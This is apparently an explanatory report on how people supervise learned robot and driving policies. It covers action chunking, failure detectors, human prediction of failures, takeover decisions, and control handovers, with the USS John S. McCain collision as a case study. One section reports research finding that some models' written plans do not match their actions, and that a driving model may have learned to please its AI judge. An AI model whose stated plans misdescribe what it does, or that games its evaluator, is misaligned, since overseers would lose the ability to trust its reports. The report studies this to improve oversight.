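Real-time chunking keeps the actions the robot will carry out before the new chunk is ready and fills in the rest, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. The old chunk influences the next few actions strongly and later ones less, so the policy can still respond to new information.

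The real-robot tests covered 480 episodes and 28 hours. Real-time chunking's advantage in average progress was statistically significant only with the added delay. Under that delay, its performance held steady while synchronous execution slowed down. These are good results for smooth and effective control, though the researchers were testing their own method.

Fewer abrupt changes of route should make the robot easier for an operator to follow. But with a typical delay of about six actions at 50 per second, the method guarantees only about 0.12 seconds of the one-second chunk of queued movement. A display that showed the whole chunk as the robot's plan would be misleading, because most of it could still change.

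### How many runs an operator would have to watch

Operators can learn a policy's common behaviour by watching it, but this is unreliable for rare actions. If a robot takes an unusual action in 5 percent of runs, the probability of not seeing it in ten independent runs is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. An operator would need to watch 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

| How often the action occurs | Chance of missing it in ten runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
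|---|---|---|
| 20% of runs | 11% | 14 |
| 5% of runs | 60% | 59 |
| 1% of runs | 90% | 299 |

The same arithmetic applies to tests of a policy. Zhu and colleagues reported that their fully trained policies succeeded in all 20 trials on each of five tasks. A policy that fails 5 percent of the time on a task would have a 36 percent chance of passing all 20 trials of it.

A choice that is rare in each chunk can be common over a whole task. Suppose a task takes 30 seconds, the policy generates a chunk every half second, and each chunk has an independent 1 percent chance of an unusual movement. The robot would then make at least one such movement in about 45 percent of runs. Real chunks are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative, but operators need to know whether a percentage refers to a chunk or a run.

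All these calculations assume the odds stay the same. In a real kitchen or warehouse, the objects, lighting and robot position vary, so 59 runs would not be 59 samples of one situation. Pilots have a similar problem with exceptions they rarely encounter, as on Asiana flight 214. An autopilot's designers can describe those exceptions in a manual, but nobody can describe a policy's unusual movement until someone has found it.

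### Does the robot follow its own text?

A text plan might spare operators some of this watching, but only if it predicted the robot's movements. It would not also have to describe how the neural network produced them. Researchers use "faithful" for both properties. A plan could match the robot's actions in every test and still be a rationalisation, which might stop matching them in an unfamiliar situation.

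When Wu and colleagues trained their policy on their smallest dataset, its plans were completely accurate on familiar tasks. Most failures came from actions that did not carry out the plan. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese. An operator who read that plan would have wrongly expected the robot to pick up the soup.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch in DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes text before each chunk of ten actions. They searched the text for intentions to grasp or release something, then checked in the simulator whether the robot's fingers moved by more than 2 millimetres. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0 percent of cases and the opposite way in 14.9 percent. In the other 76.1 percent, they did not move detectably.

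The 76.1 percent may include cases where the robot was following the text. A robot may need more than ten actions to reach an object before grasping it, and fingers that have already closed on something cannot close much further. Movements in the wrong direction are harder to explain this way. When the text called for releasing an object, the fingers closed in 23.7 percent of cases and opened in only 8.7 percent.

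The researchers also replaced the text and ran the policy on 100 simulated episodes for each version:

| Text supplied to the policy | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Its own text | 86 |
| Correct text | 89 |
| Text with the intended actions reversed | 91 |
| Gibberish | 90 |
| No text | 91 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points. Replacing the text with gibberish still changed the gripper command in about 22 percent of chunks, but changing its meaning did not consistently change the robot's behavior in the corresponding direction. An operator reading DeepThinkVLA's text would therefore learn little about the robot's next movement.

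The same study found a much closer connection in Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one scene, its text called for accelerating through a junction because the light for traffic going straight was green, but the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted text that called for stopping, the planned path slowed towards a stop. They then used a second model to steer the text towards more accurate statements, and the collision rate on 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 15.3 to 10.7 percent.

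This shows that Alpamayo's text can influence its driving, but not that its driving always follows the text. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, added artificial hazards to pictures of real roads. In a scene with a falling cyclist, Alpamayo generated a plan to yield but steered without slowing down. Another model generated text calling for it to slow down, but planned a path that sped up.

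Foutter and colleagues also trained several versions of a driving model and tested them on about 20,000 German driving scenes. After basic training on demonstrations, the planned path matched the stated manoeuvre in 60.1 percent of cases. Further training for accurate paths raised this to 73.6 percent, and rewarding consistent text as well raised it to 82.5 percent. The best version's text would still mislead a reader about one time in six.

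The improvement may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, labelled the examples used to train the reward and also judged the final results, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce what Gemini rates highly. The researchers checked Gemini against four people on 100 examples, and it usually agreed with the majority. The evidence for better responses to rare hazards is much weaker. In 66 artificial scenes, the best model responded correctly in both its text and its path in about five (7.6 percent), compared with about three (4.6 percent) for Alpamayo.

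A robot policy's text can also fail to match its actions because of timing. *Fast ECoT* (2025) made a policy act after generating only part of its text and measured how much the action changed. Actions generally depended less on the text when the software generated text and actions asynchronously, probably because the text lagged behind the movement. An operator could then be reading an explanation of something the robot had already finished.

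Software can also check actions against the text plan before the robot moves. Wu and colleagues generated ten possible action sequences, simulated their results, and had another AI model compare each predicted final image with the plan. The robot carried out the first sequence that passed. This method succeeded 94 to 97 percent of the time on familiar tasks. When the background and camera viewpoint changed, success fell to 45 percent, still more than 17 points above the next-best method. These tests used the simulator to predict the results. A real robot would need a model of its surroundings, and errors in that model could let a bad action pass.

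### Disagreement as a warning

Another detector, STAC, compares the overlapping parts of successive chunks and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Yu and colleagues tested it against their own detector, FLOAT, which measures how far a run has departed from the human demonstrations. On four real tasks, including folding a towel and hanging up a mug, FLOAT averaged nearly 95 percent accuracy, more than 20 percent higher than STAC. Adding STAC's alarms to FLOAT's made little difference.

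Disagreement is an imperfect sign of failure. A policy may alternate between two good routes, or consistently produce the same bad grasp. FLOAT raised a false alarm when a robot took unusually long to grasp a mug but eventually succeeded, and it detected one failure only after a delay. In a separate comparison, its accuracy on the mug task was about 80 percent. An alarm at any time during a failed run counted as correct, so this figure does not show whether an operator would have had time to help.

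STAC may be more useful for telling operators that they cannot predict the next movement, even if that movement would succeed. Software could generate many chunks from the current image without moving the robot and show that, for example, 70 percent go left and 30 percent go right. Generating 59 chunks would give it a 95 percent chance of finding a movement that has a 5 percent probability. This forecast would cover only the next chunk, and the computation might take too long on a moving robot. The comparison of STAC and FLOAT did not test whether such a display would help people.

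### Familiar movements and fixed randomness

Learned policies are arguably easier to predict than their internal workings suggest. Many are trained on demonstrations by people teleoperating the same robot, so their movements may look familiar, especially to someone who provided the demonstrations. An operator can recognise a hand reaching for a cup without a list of modes. The left-or-right choice may also become obvious soon after the robot starts moving, with plenty of time to stop it.

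FLOAT's results partly support this argument, because successful runs tended to stay closer to the demonstrations than failed ones. But the results also suggest that familiarity is least helpful when the operator most needs it, because a robot that requires a takeover has often moved away from what people showed it.

These experiments measured success, speed, smooth movement, or the accuracy of text or alarms, but none measured how often a robot surprised its operator. Their results can't be compared with the roughly three surprises a year that Dutch pilots reported, so the argument from familiarity remains plausible but untested.

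Engineers can also remove the randomness by starting a flow policy from the same noise every time and having a language model always choose the most likely next word. Karnik and colleagues found that texts generated this way for the same scene were often almost identical. Removing the randomness helps engineers reproduce a surprising movement from a recording, as long as they saved everything the policy received.

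Fixing the starting noise does not make the policy predictable when the scene changes. In the left-or-right example, suppose engineers fix the noise at 0.1. When the two routes are equally likely, any positive number leads to the right. If a slightly different camera angle lowers the probability of going right from 50 to 45 percent, then under an exact calculation only numbers above about 0.126 lead to the right. The noise of 0.1 now sends the robot left, and an operator might not notice that the camera angle had changed.

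Tests also show that real policies can be sensitive to changes that people might consider minor. DeepThinkVLA succeeds nearly every time on a standard set of simulated tasks, but its success rate falls to 78.9 percent when researchers change textures and lighting or add distracting objects. That figure measures success, not whether the robot takes a different route, so it is indirect evidence about predictability.

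Replacing a diffusion policy with a simpler deterministic one could make the robot harder to predict. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) finds that small errors in simple imitation policies can compound as the robot moves, even in a physical system that is stable by itself. Its experiments suggest that action chunks and more complex policies can avoid some of this problem. A policy that always made the same choice in the same situation would help an operator little if its errors kept leading it into new situations.

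## How well do people predict when a learned system will fail?

People are only moderately good at predicting when a learned robot will fail. In experiments, they often took control unnecessarily and struggled to supervise several robots at once. Well-chosen examples of a policy's behaviour helped them tell a better policy from a worse one, but did not stop the unnecessary takeovers.

### Scoring a prediction

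"Predicting failure" can mean several things, and a person may be good at one and bad at another.

| When | What the person must judge | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Before a run | Will the robot succeed? | Share of correct predictions, and calibration |
| During a run | Is it about to fail? | Misses, false alarms and how early the person noticed |
| Across many runs | In what kinds of situation does it fail? | Predictions for situations the person has not seen |

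A miss is a failure the person did not foresee, and it leads an operator to take over late. A false alarm is a predicted failure that would not have happened, and it leads to a needless takeover. A person is well calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often the robot succeeds. For example, the robot succeeds in 80 percent of the runs to which they give an 80 percent chance of success.

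The share of correct predictions can be misleading by itself. If a robot succeeds in 90 percent of runs, someone who always predicts success is right 90 percent of the time but misses every failure. Researchers therefore often use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures predicted correctly and the share of successes predicted correctly. Someone who always predicts success scores 50 percent on this measure, the same as random guessing.

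### Before the robot starts

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues showed people videos of 16 household tasks from published robot evaluations, such as putting a carrot on a plate (*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, 2026). They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. Before each video, participants saw a picture of the scene and up to four pieces of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely way of failing, and the same two facts about a similar task. The "estimates" were measured results, so they were as accurate as the original evaluations.

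When participants saw the estimated success rate, they predicted the outcome correctly 61.9 percent of the time. They would have done better by predicting success every time. The robots succeeded about 66 percent of the time on average, and the researchers chose successful or failed videos at random in line with each task's real rate.

However, the method probably understates what people knew. The researchers inferred predictions from participants' confidence in the robot instead of asking for them directly. Participants who agreed that they were confident were counted as predicting success, and all others, including those who answered "neutral", as predicting failure. One participant wrote that an estimate below 70 percent "felt iffy". Someone with that standard would be counted as predicting failure for a robot with a 60 percent success rate, and would usually be wrong, even though they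 understood the number.

None of the other information significantly improved accuracy. Yet 84 percent of participants found the success rate on a similar task useful, slightly more than the 79 percent who found the estimate for the task itself useful. A description of a likely failure may still help in ways that accuracy doesn't measure, because an operator who knows that the robot might drop a vase can get ready to catch it.

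Participants may also have been overconfident. When they were most confident of success, the average estimate they were shown was only about 76 percent. But they rated their confidence with answers such as "strongly agree" rather than probabilities, so the study could not measure calibration properly.

Operators may have even less information than these participants did. *MILE* (2025), which tested a model of when people intervene, showed its 10 participants three runs of a robot policy before letting them take over whenever they liked. Even a policy that fails fairly often can easily succeed three times in a row.

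### Choosing which examples to show

Rather than show more runs, engineers can pick out the moments that matter. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, define a critical state as one in which acting at random would be much worse than acting well. They calculate this from Q(s, a), the policy's own learned estimate of the future reward after taking action a in state s:

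criticality = highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over all actions

Suppose a car can steer left, steer right or go straight. On an empty road the three actions might be worth 9, 9 and 10, which gives a criticality of about 0.7. If only one action avoids a crash, they might be worth 1, 1 and 10, which gives a criticality of 6.

In the main experiment, 60 people judged two neural networks that steered a simulated car past slower traffic. The networks crashed about equally often, once per 700 and once per 640 time steps, but the second failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. One group saw each network in ten critical states, another saw each in random states, and a third watched each drive for a minute. Everyone then looked at pictures of traffic and rated how likely they would be to take control. Only the group that had seen critical states rated themselves significantly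 more likely to take over from the second network than from the first.

The same group was also less inclined than the others to take over in critical situations, whichever policy was driving. The researchers wanted this with the better policy, but it could be dangerous with the worse one.

In an earlier experiment with 72 people and the video game Pong, some participants saw the policy act correctly in the two kinds of critical state that the researchers would later ask about. Almost half of them still chose to take control needlessly in such a state. Participants trusted a policy significantly less after seeing it make a wrong move, but not after seeing a set of examples that left out an important situation.

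A policy that has not learned that a situation is dangerous will not list it as critical, which is a serious weakness. The operator has to notice the omission, such as the lack of any example in which the car stops for a pedestrian. People supervising automation are already bad at noticing when an expected event does not happen.

Takeover choices also depend on both what a person expects the robot to do and how much risk they will accept. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) separates the two by having participants learn the policies of two robots on small grids and then predict what each will do in new layouts. One of the robots delivers packages while avoiding mud and seeking out recharging stations. These predictions are a cleaner test of knowledge than takeover choices, but a robot with five or six possible actions is far simpler than one that moves an arm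 through a kitchen.

### Novices step in earlier

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (January 2026) reported how 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. Eleven were novices, 11 had intermediate experience and five were experienced. Each watched four recorded runs and could intervene once per run by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to.

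Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators. They reacted to visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while experienced operators gave it time to free itself. The researchers then simulated what would have happened after each intervention. Robots helped by intermediate and experienced operators later explored more of the tunnels than robots left alone, but novices' help made no significant difference. In one scenario, the robot did better without any human help.

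The robot does not seem to have used a learned policy. Jiang and colleagues describe software that builds a map from laser measurements and plans a route through it, and they do not say that its behaviour was learned from data. The operator's map also showed the planned route, information that a learned policy may not provide. The study is therefore evidence about how experience affects supervision, and only indirect evidence about learned policies.

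The study's statistics also make the difference in timing look more certain than it is, because the analysis treats 108 interventions as independent when they came from 27 people who each made four. Because the researchers planned a failure in every scenario, they could measure when people stepped in but not how well people distinguish a failing run from a good one.

The confidence ratings are more worrying than the timing. On a ten-point scale, novices averaged 7.0, experienced operators 6.8 and the intermediate group 4.2. Only 19 people gave ratings, so the exact figures mean little, but the novices evidently did not realize that their interventions were achieving less. Most participants, especially the novices, wanted the robot to ask for help.

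### Late takeovers and needless ones

Whether novices are wrong to step in early depends on how much harm a delay could do. They can usually wait another ten seconds if a robot is stuck in a tunnel, but not if a car is approaching a pedestrian.

Suppose a robot would fail in 10 of 100 runs. A cautious operator takes over in time in nine of those, but takes over needlessly in 30 of the 90 good runs. A patient operator takes over in time in only six of the failing runs, and needlessly in five of the good ones. Each needless takeover wastes two minutes.

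| | Cautious operator | Patient operator |
|---|---|---|
| Late takeovers | 1 | 4 |
| Needless takeovers | 30 | 5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 78% | 77% |
| Time lost if a late takeover costs 10 minutes | 70 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Time lost if a late takeover costs 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 250 minutes |

The patient and cautious operators are almost equally accurate. The patient operator does better when a failure means picking up some spilled marbles, but the cautious one does much better when it means repairing the robot. They do equally well when a late takeover loses about 17 minutes.

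The same figures can be used to work out how sure an operator should be of a failure before taking over. If p is the probability of failure, leaving the robot alone loses 60p minutes on average and taking over loses 2(1 − p). Taking over therefore loses less time whenever p is above about 3 percent. If a late takeover loses only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. By this reasoning, the Pong players who took over from a policy they had seen act correctly may have been acting reasonably, because one or two good examples cannot show that a policy is 97 percent reliable.

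Needless takeovers are also hard to learn from, because an operator who takes control never finds out whether the robot would have recovered. In the tunnel study, the simulation stopped as soon as a participant placed a waypoint. Showing operators what the robot would have done next might teach them to be more patient, at least in training, where a simulator can continue the run.

### People and automatic detectors

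Automatic failure detectors have the same tradeoff between misses and false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a detector that combines two signals, unfamiliar observations and high uncertainty in the policy's actions. Requiring both signals reduced false alarms, and the detector still predicted 91 percent of failures. Accepting either signal gave earlier warnings and missed fewer failures. The paper recommends considering this second option when a failure could injure someone or break something expensive.

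To find out whether people or detectors predict failures better, researchers have to give both the same task. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) did this with a simulated robot that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Its detector signals for help when the robot's situation is unlike its training data or when its estimated chance of success is low. It measures unfamiliarity by how much the actions differ among several copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data. The user chooses how often the detector may signal, such as in at most 1 percent of time steps, and the software sets the thresholds to match.

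Ten people each supervised three of these robots at once. In one arrangement, they watched all three and decided when to step in. In the others, they played a memory card game, and software alerted them when to step in.

| Who decided when to intervene | Average successes | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 5.1 | 10.6 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 |

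ThriftyDAgger did best, but the two older detectors did no better than people, so automating detection was not enough to beat human judgement. With a single robot, human judgement and ThriftyDAgger both led to success in all 20 simulated trials and in all 15 trials of a real robot routing a cable. People seem to have struggled with three robots because they had to divide their attention, not because they could not recognise trouble. The results also depend on how long each intervention lasted and which robot got help first, so they do not measure failure detection alone.

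Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as

burden = number of interventions × (time lost in switching + actions per intervention)

This leaves out the time people spend watching, so it makes letting them decide for themselves look better than it is. People who decide for themselves have to watch continuously and can do nothing else.

In ARMADA, operators help several robots, and a detector called FLOAT detects failures. Yu and colleagues did not measure how accurately people would have noticed the same failures, but they did compare ARMADA with Sirius, a system that needs a person to watch full time. Over three rounds, ARMADA's policies improved more than four times as much as Sirius's. This does not show that FLOAT detects failures better than a person, because ARMADA also rewinds the robot after a failure, and the gains were noticeably smaller without rewinding.

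FLOAT's accuracy is also a poor guide to how often an operator would respond to a false alarm. On the mug-hanging task, it caught about 78 percent of failed runs and raised no alarm in about 82 percent of successful ones. If the robot failed in 10 of 100 runs, FLOAT would raise about eight correct alarms and 16 false ones, so two-thirds of the operator's trips to the robot would be unnecessary. FLOAT also reacts to a run that has already departed from the demonstrations, so it may detect a failure without having predicted it.

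Software has difficulty judging whether a robot has succeeded, even after the run is finished. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 AI models on recordings of 2,197 robot attempts, asking whether each attempt had succeeded. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 77 percent. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two small parts are touching, no model did better than 60 percent. The researchers examined one model's reasoning and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was ambiguous.

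Cropping the image to the decisive area raised the best model's score by 2.3 percentage points. The benchmark compares models only with each other, not with people, but a remote operator watching a wide camera view might also struggle to see whether a peg has gone in.

### Learning where an AI system goes wrong

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal et al., 2019) calls the division between the cases an AI system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. Knowing this boundary would make it easier for operators to predict failures. In the paper's experiments, people decided whether to accept an AI system's recommendations. The simplicity and consistency of the error boundary affected how well people understood the system and how well they performed with it.

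A robot that drops every shiny cup and no others has a simple and consistent error boundary, which an operator could learn after a few drops. If it drops only cups that are shiny, full and on the left, the operator has many more possible rules to eliminate. With five yes-or-no properties, there are 10 possible rules that mention one property and 80 that mention three. The boundary is even harder to learn if the robot drops such cups only some of the time. An operator who sees it carry a cup safely can no longer eliminate a wrong rule that says it drops cups of that kind, because the robot may have carried that one safely by chance.

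People are likely to find it hard to predict when a learned policy will fail. Its failures can depend on combinations of lighting, position and background, and random sampling can produce different outcomes in the same scene.

People also use a system's performance on one kind of task to predict how it will do on another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such judgements across 79 tasks. After seeing a language model get something right or wrong, participants judged where else it would succeed. Their judgements were consistent enough for software to predict, but did not always match the models' abilities. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

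A person who sees a model solve a hard problem may start trusting it with problems that look easier, some of which it gets wrong. The same person would not have trusted a weaker model with those problems. The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, so it cannot show which tasks people would misjudge with current ones.

### From text to robots

These findings suggest that people will overgeneralise from a robot's successes and will learn simple failure patterns faster than complicated ones. The robot experiments give this some support. Sheidlower and colleagues found that a success rate on a similar task did not significantly improve participants' predictions, although participants valued it. Nineteen of them said its usefulness depended on how similar the tasks were. Even the researchers found similarity hard to define, and had three colleagues match the tasks by hand.

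The numbers from experiments with language models do not carry over to robots, because the tasks are too different. A person can reread a language model's answer and check it before acting, and one wrong answer need not affect the next question. A robot's mistake develops while the operator watches, changes what the robot sees next, and may leave the operator only a second or two to step in. Experiments with text therefore cannot measure how late people take over. But people have watched objects slip and tip over all their lives, and may recognise a bad grasp more easily than a false sentence.

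In several of the robot experiments, participants did not supervise the robot live. Huang and colleagues asked about still pictures, and Sheidlower and colleagues asked for predictions before each video began. To measure both late and needless takeovers, researchers would need to have people supervise a learned policy live, then continue running the policy from the point of each takeover, in simulation or on many matched trials, to see whether it would have failed.

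## How can both sides be sure who has control?

An operator may decide to take over in time and still fail, because the transfer does not happen or because one side does not notice that it has. Then either both act on the machine at once, or neither acts because each leaves it to the other. Pilots guard against both errors with a positive exchange of control, a spoken or signalled procedure in which both parties confirm who has control. A robot or a car can carry out most of this procedure, but it cannot check that the person taking over understands the situation.

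### Three steps and a look

The FAA's *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) recommends a procedure for handing over control to all pilots, especially students and their instructors, because misunderstandings about who was flying had led to numerous accidents. An instructor handing over control says, "You have the flight controls." The student answers, "I have the flight controls." The instructor then repeats, "You have the flight controls," and looks to check that the student has them. A student giving the controls back follows the same steps and keeps flying until the instructor says, "I have the flight controls."

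| Step | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Offer | The student takes the controls while the instructor is still flying, so both fly |
| Acceptance | The instructor lets go although the student did not hear the offer, so neither flies |
| Confirmation | The student cannot tell whether the instructor heard the acceptance and is letting go, so both may fly |
| Visual check | The words are right, but one pilot has not taken hold or has not let go |

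The pilot giving up control holds on until the other accepts, so if one of them misses a phrase, both will probably be on the controls rather than neither. That is usually safer, but it still has risks. The FAA warns that anxious students can be "incredibly strong" and that an instructor may have to fight them for control.

The visual check matters because people do not always do what they have just said. AOPA's *You have the flight controls*, an article from a US pilots' association, describes a pilot on a practical exam whose hands and feet crept back to the controls until the other pilot could feel his inputs. The FAA only recommended the visual check in 1995, but its later *Airplane Flying Handbook* makes it part of the procedure. The wording also matters because pilots fly with many different colleagues. The US Navy's *Assuming Control of the Aircraft* requires them all to use the word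 "controls".

The main reasons to believe the exchange works are the strong logic of its steps and its long use. The FAA calls it "proven", but its circular gives no accident counts and no comparison with pilots who do not use it.

Words alone cannot make both sides completely certain, because whoever speaks last does not know whether the other person heard. Adding another reply only moves the doubt to that reply, which computer scientists call the two generals' problem. In a cockpit, a pilot can settle the doubt by glancing at the other pilot's hands. A remote operator cannot do this and needs another way to check.

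### USS John S. McCain, 2017

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) explains that the steering was working but control of it had moved to the next station, which the crew mistook for a loss of steering.

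The bridge had two neighbouring stations, the helm and the lee helm, and one helmsman was handling both steering and engine thrust. Because the waterway was so busy, the commanding officer, Alfredo Sanchez, wanted one person to steer at the helm and another to control thrust at the lee helm. According to Professional Mariner, the crew moved control of the port throttle to the lee helm at about 5:20. At 5:20:39, steering moved there too, and the steering mode changed from backup manual to computer-assisted manual. The NTSB concluded, in findings reprinted by PassageMaker, that somebody at the lee helm probably transferred steering alone and by accident.

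The controls at the helm now did nothing, because steering had passed to the lee helm, where the sailor had not meant to take it. The rudders moved from 3 degrees starboard to the centre, and the ship began to turn left. Nobody ordered the starboard rudder needed to hold the course, because the crew thought it would have no effect. This was the error in which neither party acts, and it happened even though the rudders worked and the two sailors were sitting side by side.

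The crew then slowed the ship, which made the turn worse. The two throttles were not ganged (linked to move together), and the lee helmsman reduced only the port one. The port shaft dropped to 44 revolutions per minute while the starboard shaft stayed at 87, and the uneven thrust pushed the bow further left. Nobody else on the bridge checked how he carried out the order.

For 26 seconds from 5:23, control passed back and forth between the bridge and a third station, aft steering, and an input from aft steering briefly swung the rudders hard to port. Professional Mariner writes that the bridge crew eventually regained control and steered to starboard, less than a minute before the collision. The Navy's report, as Paradies (2017) quotes it, attributes this to aft steering. The correction came too late to prevent the collision, which happened within three minutes of the start of the turn, according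 to Singapore's official report, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018).

To prevent accidental transfers, the ship's normal computer-assisted mode required two people to act before steering could move from one station to another. Backup manual mode removed that requirement. According to the Navy report, "the offer of control existed at all the other control stations". A pilot offers control to one person at one moment, but this offer was always open, and anyone could accept it without the helmsman knowing.

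Accounts differ on why Sanchez used backup manual mode. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision* (2019) quotes him as saying it gave a "more direct form of communication" between the steering and the console, and notes that he did not cite recent alarms as a reason. According to gCaptain, he distrusted the system after many alarms, most of them false, including more than 60 "major steering faults" that month. In both accounts, he chose the mode because he was more comfortable with it, and he gave too little weight to the check it removed.

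### What a confirmed exchange would have changed

A spoken exchange might not have prevented the accident, because two sailors could have said the right words about the throttles while one of them touched the steering control. The equipment would have needed to show the helmsman that the lee helm was requesting steering, and to transfer it only after the helmsman accepted. The two-person rule in computer-assisted mode was close to this. If the spoken exchange had named each control separately, it would also have shown that the port throttle had moved and the starboard throttle had not.

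Confirming who had control would not have linked the throttles, so a lee helmsman could still have slowed one engine and forgotten the other. It also would not have helped with fatigue (the lee helmsman reported not sleeping the night before) or with the decision to rearrange the controls so close to other ships.

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) names the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause. The bridge's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and training had not ensured that the crew could do it. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system stay in computer-assisted modes except in emergencies, and that the Navy write the missing procedures. In 2019, the Navy announced that it would replace the touch screens with mechanical controls.

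### The exchange as a state machine

Engineers can write the pilots' procedure as a state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. The version below, for an operator taking over a robot or vehicle, depends on a software gate that passes on commands from only one source at a time. The times are examples.

| State | Whose commands pass the gate | What leads to the next state | If that does not happen |
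|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The automation's | Either side requests a takeover | The automation continues |
| Readiness check | The automation's | Within 10 seconds, the software finds that the video is current and the controls respond, and the operator accepts | The request expires, and the automation continues or brings the machine to a safe stop |
| Transfer | The automation's until the switch | The automation stops sending commands, and the software discards any in the queue | The machine stops |
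| Acknowledgement | The operator's | The display shows "You have control", and within 2 seconds the operator makes an input that the machine follows | The machine stops and sounds an alarm |
| Manual | The operator's | The operator starts a handback | The operator continues |

The gate prevents two sources from controlling the machine at once, and the timeouts limit how long it can go with nobody in control. If a message is lost before the switch, the automation stays in control. After the switch, an operator who gives no input may be content with what the machine is doing, or may never have received the message. The software therefore waits for a deliberate input and checks that the machine responds to it. These steps replace the pilots' visual check.

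A similar comparison could have helped on the McCain. When the helmsman turned controls that had no effect, the console could have shown that the lee helm had control of steering. The crew would still have needed to act on the message, but they would not have been looking for a fault that did not exist.

Late messages can also cause confusion about who has control. Suppose an operator accepts a request just before the 10 seconds run out, but a slow connection delivers the acceptance afterwards. If the software acts on it, control transfers when nobody expects it. If the software silently drops it, the operator believes they have control while the automation still has it. Each request should therefore carry its own number, and the operator should see a clear refusal when a request has expired.

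A vehicle also keeps moving during a timeout. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres in two seconds, so a remote driver would need to be holding the wheel and following the road before the switch. Whether stopping is safe depends on the machine. A drone can hover and a robot arm can usually hold its position, but a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new hazard.

### What a machine can and cannot confirm

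Software can check whether the automation has stopped sending commands, whether the queue is empty and which station the gate is following. A display can show these facts about the machine reliably if the software checks the commands that reach the motors and not just the setting of a switch.

No such check exists for the operator's understanding. Pressing "accept" shows only that someone pressed the button. Sensors for hands and gaze add some evidence, but Ford's camera recorded a driver as looking through the windshield while she was holding a phone in front of her. Software could require the operator to answer a question, such as what the robot is holding, before control is transferred. That would catch an operator who had just sat down and had not looked at the scene. But it would take several seconds, and an operator could answer correctly without knowing that the robot was about to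 let go.

The pilots' exchange has the same limit, because it settles who is flying but not the aircraft's condition. The captain of Lion Air flight 610 could have completed the exchange with his first officer, who would still not have known that he had to keep trimming the nose up. A good handover also needs a short briefing. For a robot, the briefing might include that the cup is full and that the last two grasps slipped. The software around the policy could supply some of this from its records, such as the number of failed attempts, even if the policy has no readable plan.

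### Emergencies and accidental takeovers

Three steps take too long when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. The FAA tells instructors to guard the controls at all times and, when necessary, to take them and then calmly announce it. The student must then let go. SPHAIR's *Change of Controls*, from a Swiss pilot training programme, likewise allows the pilot in command to take over at any time, with the other pilot confirming afterwards. It also separates control from command, so the pilot in command keeps the right to take over even while somebody else is flying.

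The state machine needs the same shortcut. An emergency input in any state should cut off the automation and give the operator control without a readiness check, and the acknowledgement can come afterwards.

But a control that takes effect instantly can also be triggered by a bump. The first officer at Nagoya triggered the go-around lever by accident, and a wet wipe was enough to change a DC-9's autopilot mode. With a robot or a car, a bump may disengage the automation and leave the operator unaware that they have control, as the McCain's crew were.

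Designers can require a harder push or a longer press, but this also delays takeover in a real emergency. If the software ignores any push shorter than 0.2 seconds, a car at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres before the driver's push counts. Designers can also treat a brief push as temporary and return control to the automation when it ends. This limits the harm from an accidental bump, but it adds an indirect mode change. An operator who meant to take over may relax their grip for a moment and give control back to the automation without realising it.

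For a machine that can stop safely, it is probably better to separate stopping from taking control. One press stops the robot, but moving it by hand then requires the full exchange. An accidental bump only means restarting the robot. This works well for a robot arm at a workbench, much less well for a car in fast traffic, and not at all for an aircraft. Cars and aircraft need an immediate takeover with a signal that nobody could miss.

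The McCain had both kinds of protection. In the normal mode, an ordinary transfer of steering needed two people, while in an emergency a single large red button would return steering to the helm. The NTSB concluded that pressing the button when steering seemed to fail would probably have avoided the collision. Nobody pressed it, because the crew thought it sent steering to the aft station. An emergency control has to be easy to understand as well as quick to use, and operators have to practise with it.

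### Deciding when control should change hands

Two papers from August 2026 take up the question of when to transfer control. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, and again Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, treat the human and the automation as a team that shares one cost and tries to keep it low. Only one of them has control at a time. At each step, either can ask for a change:

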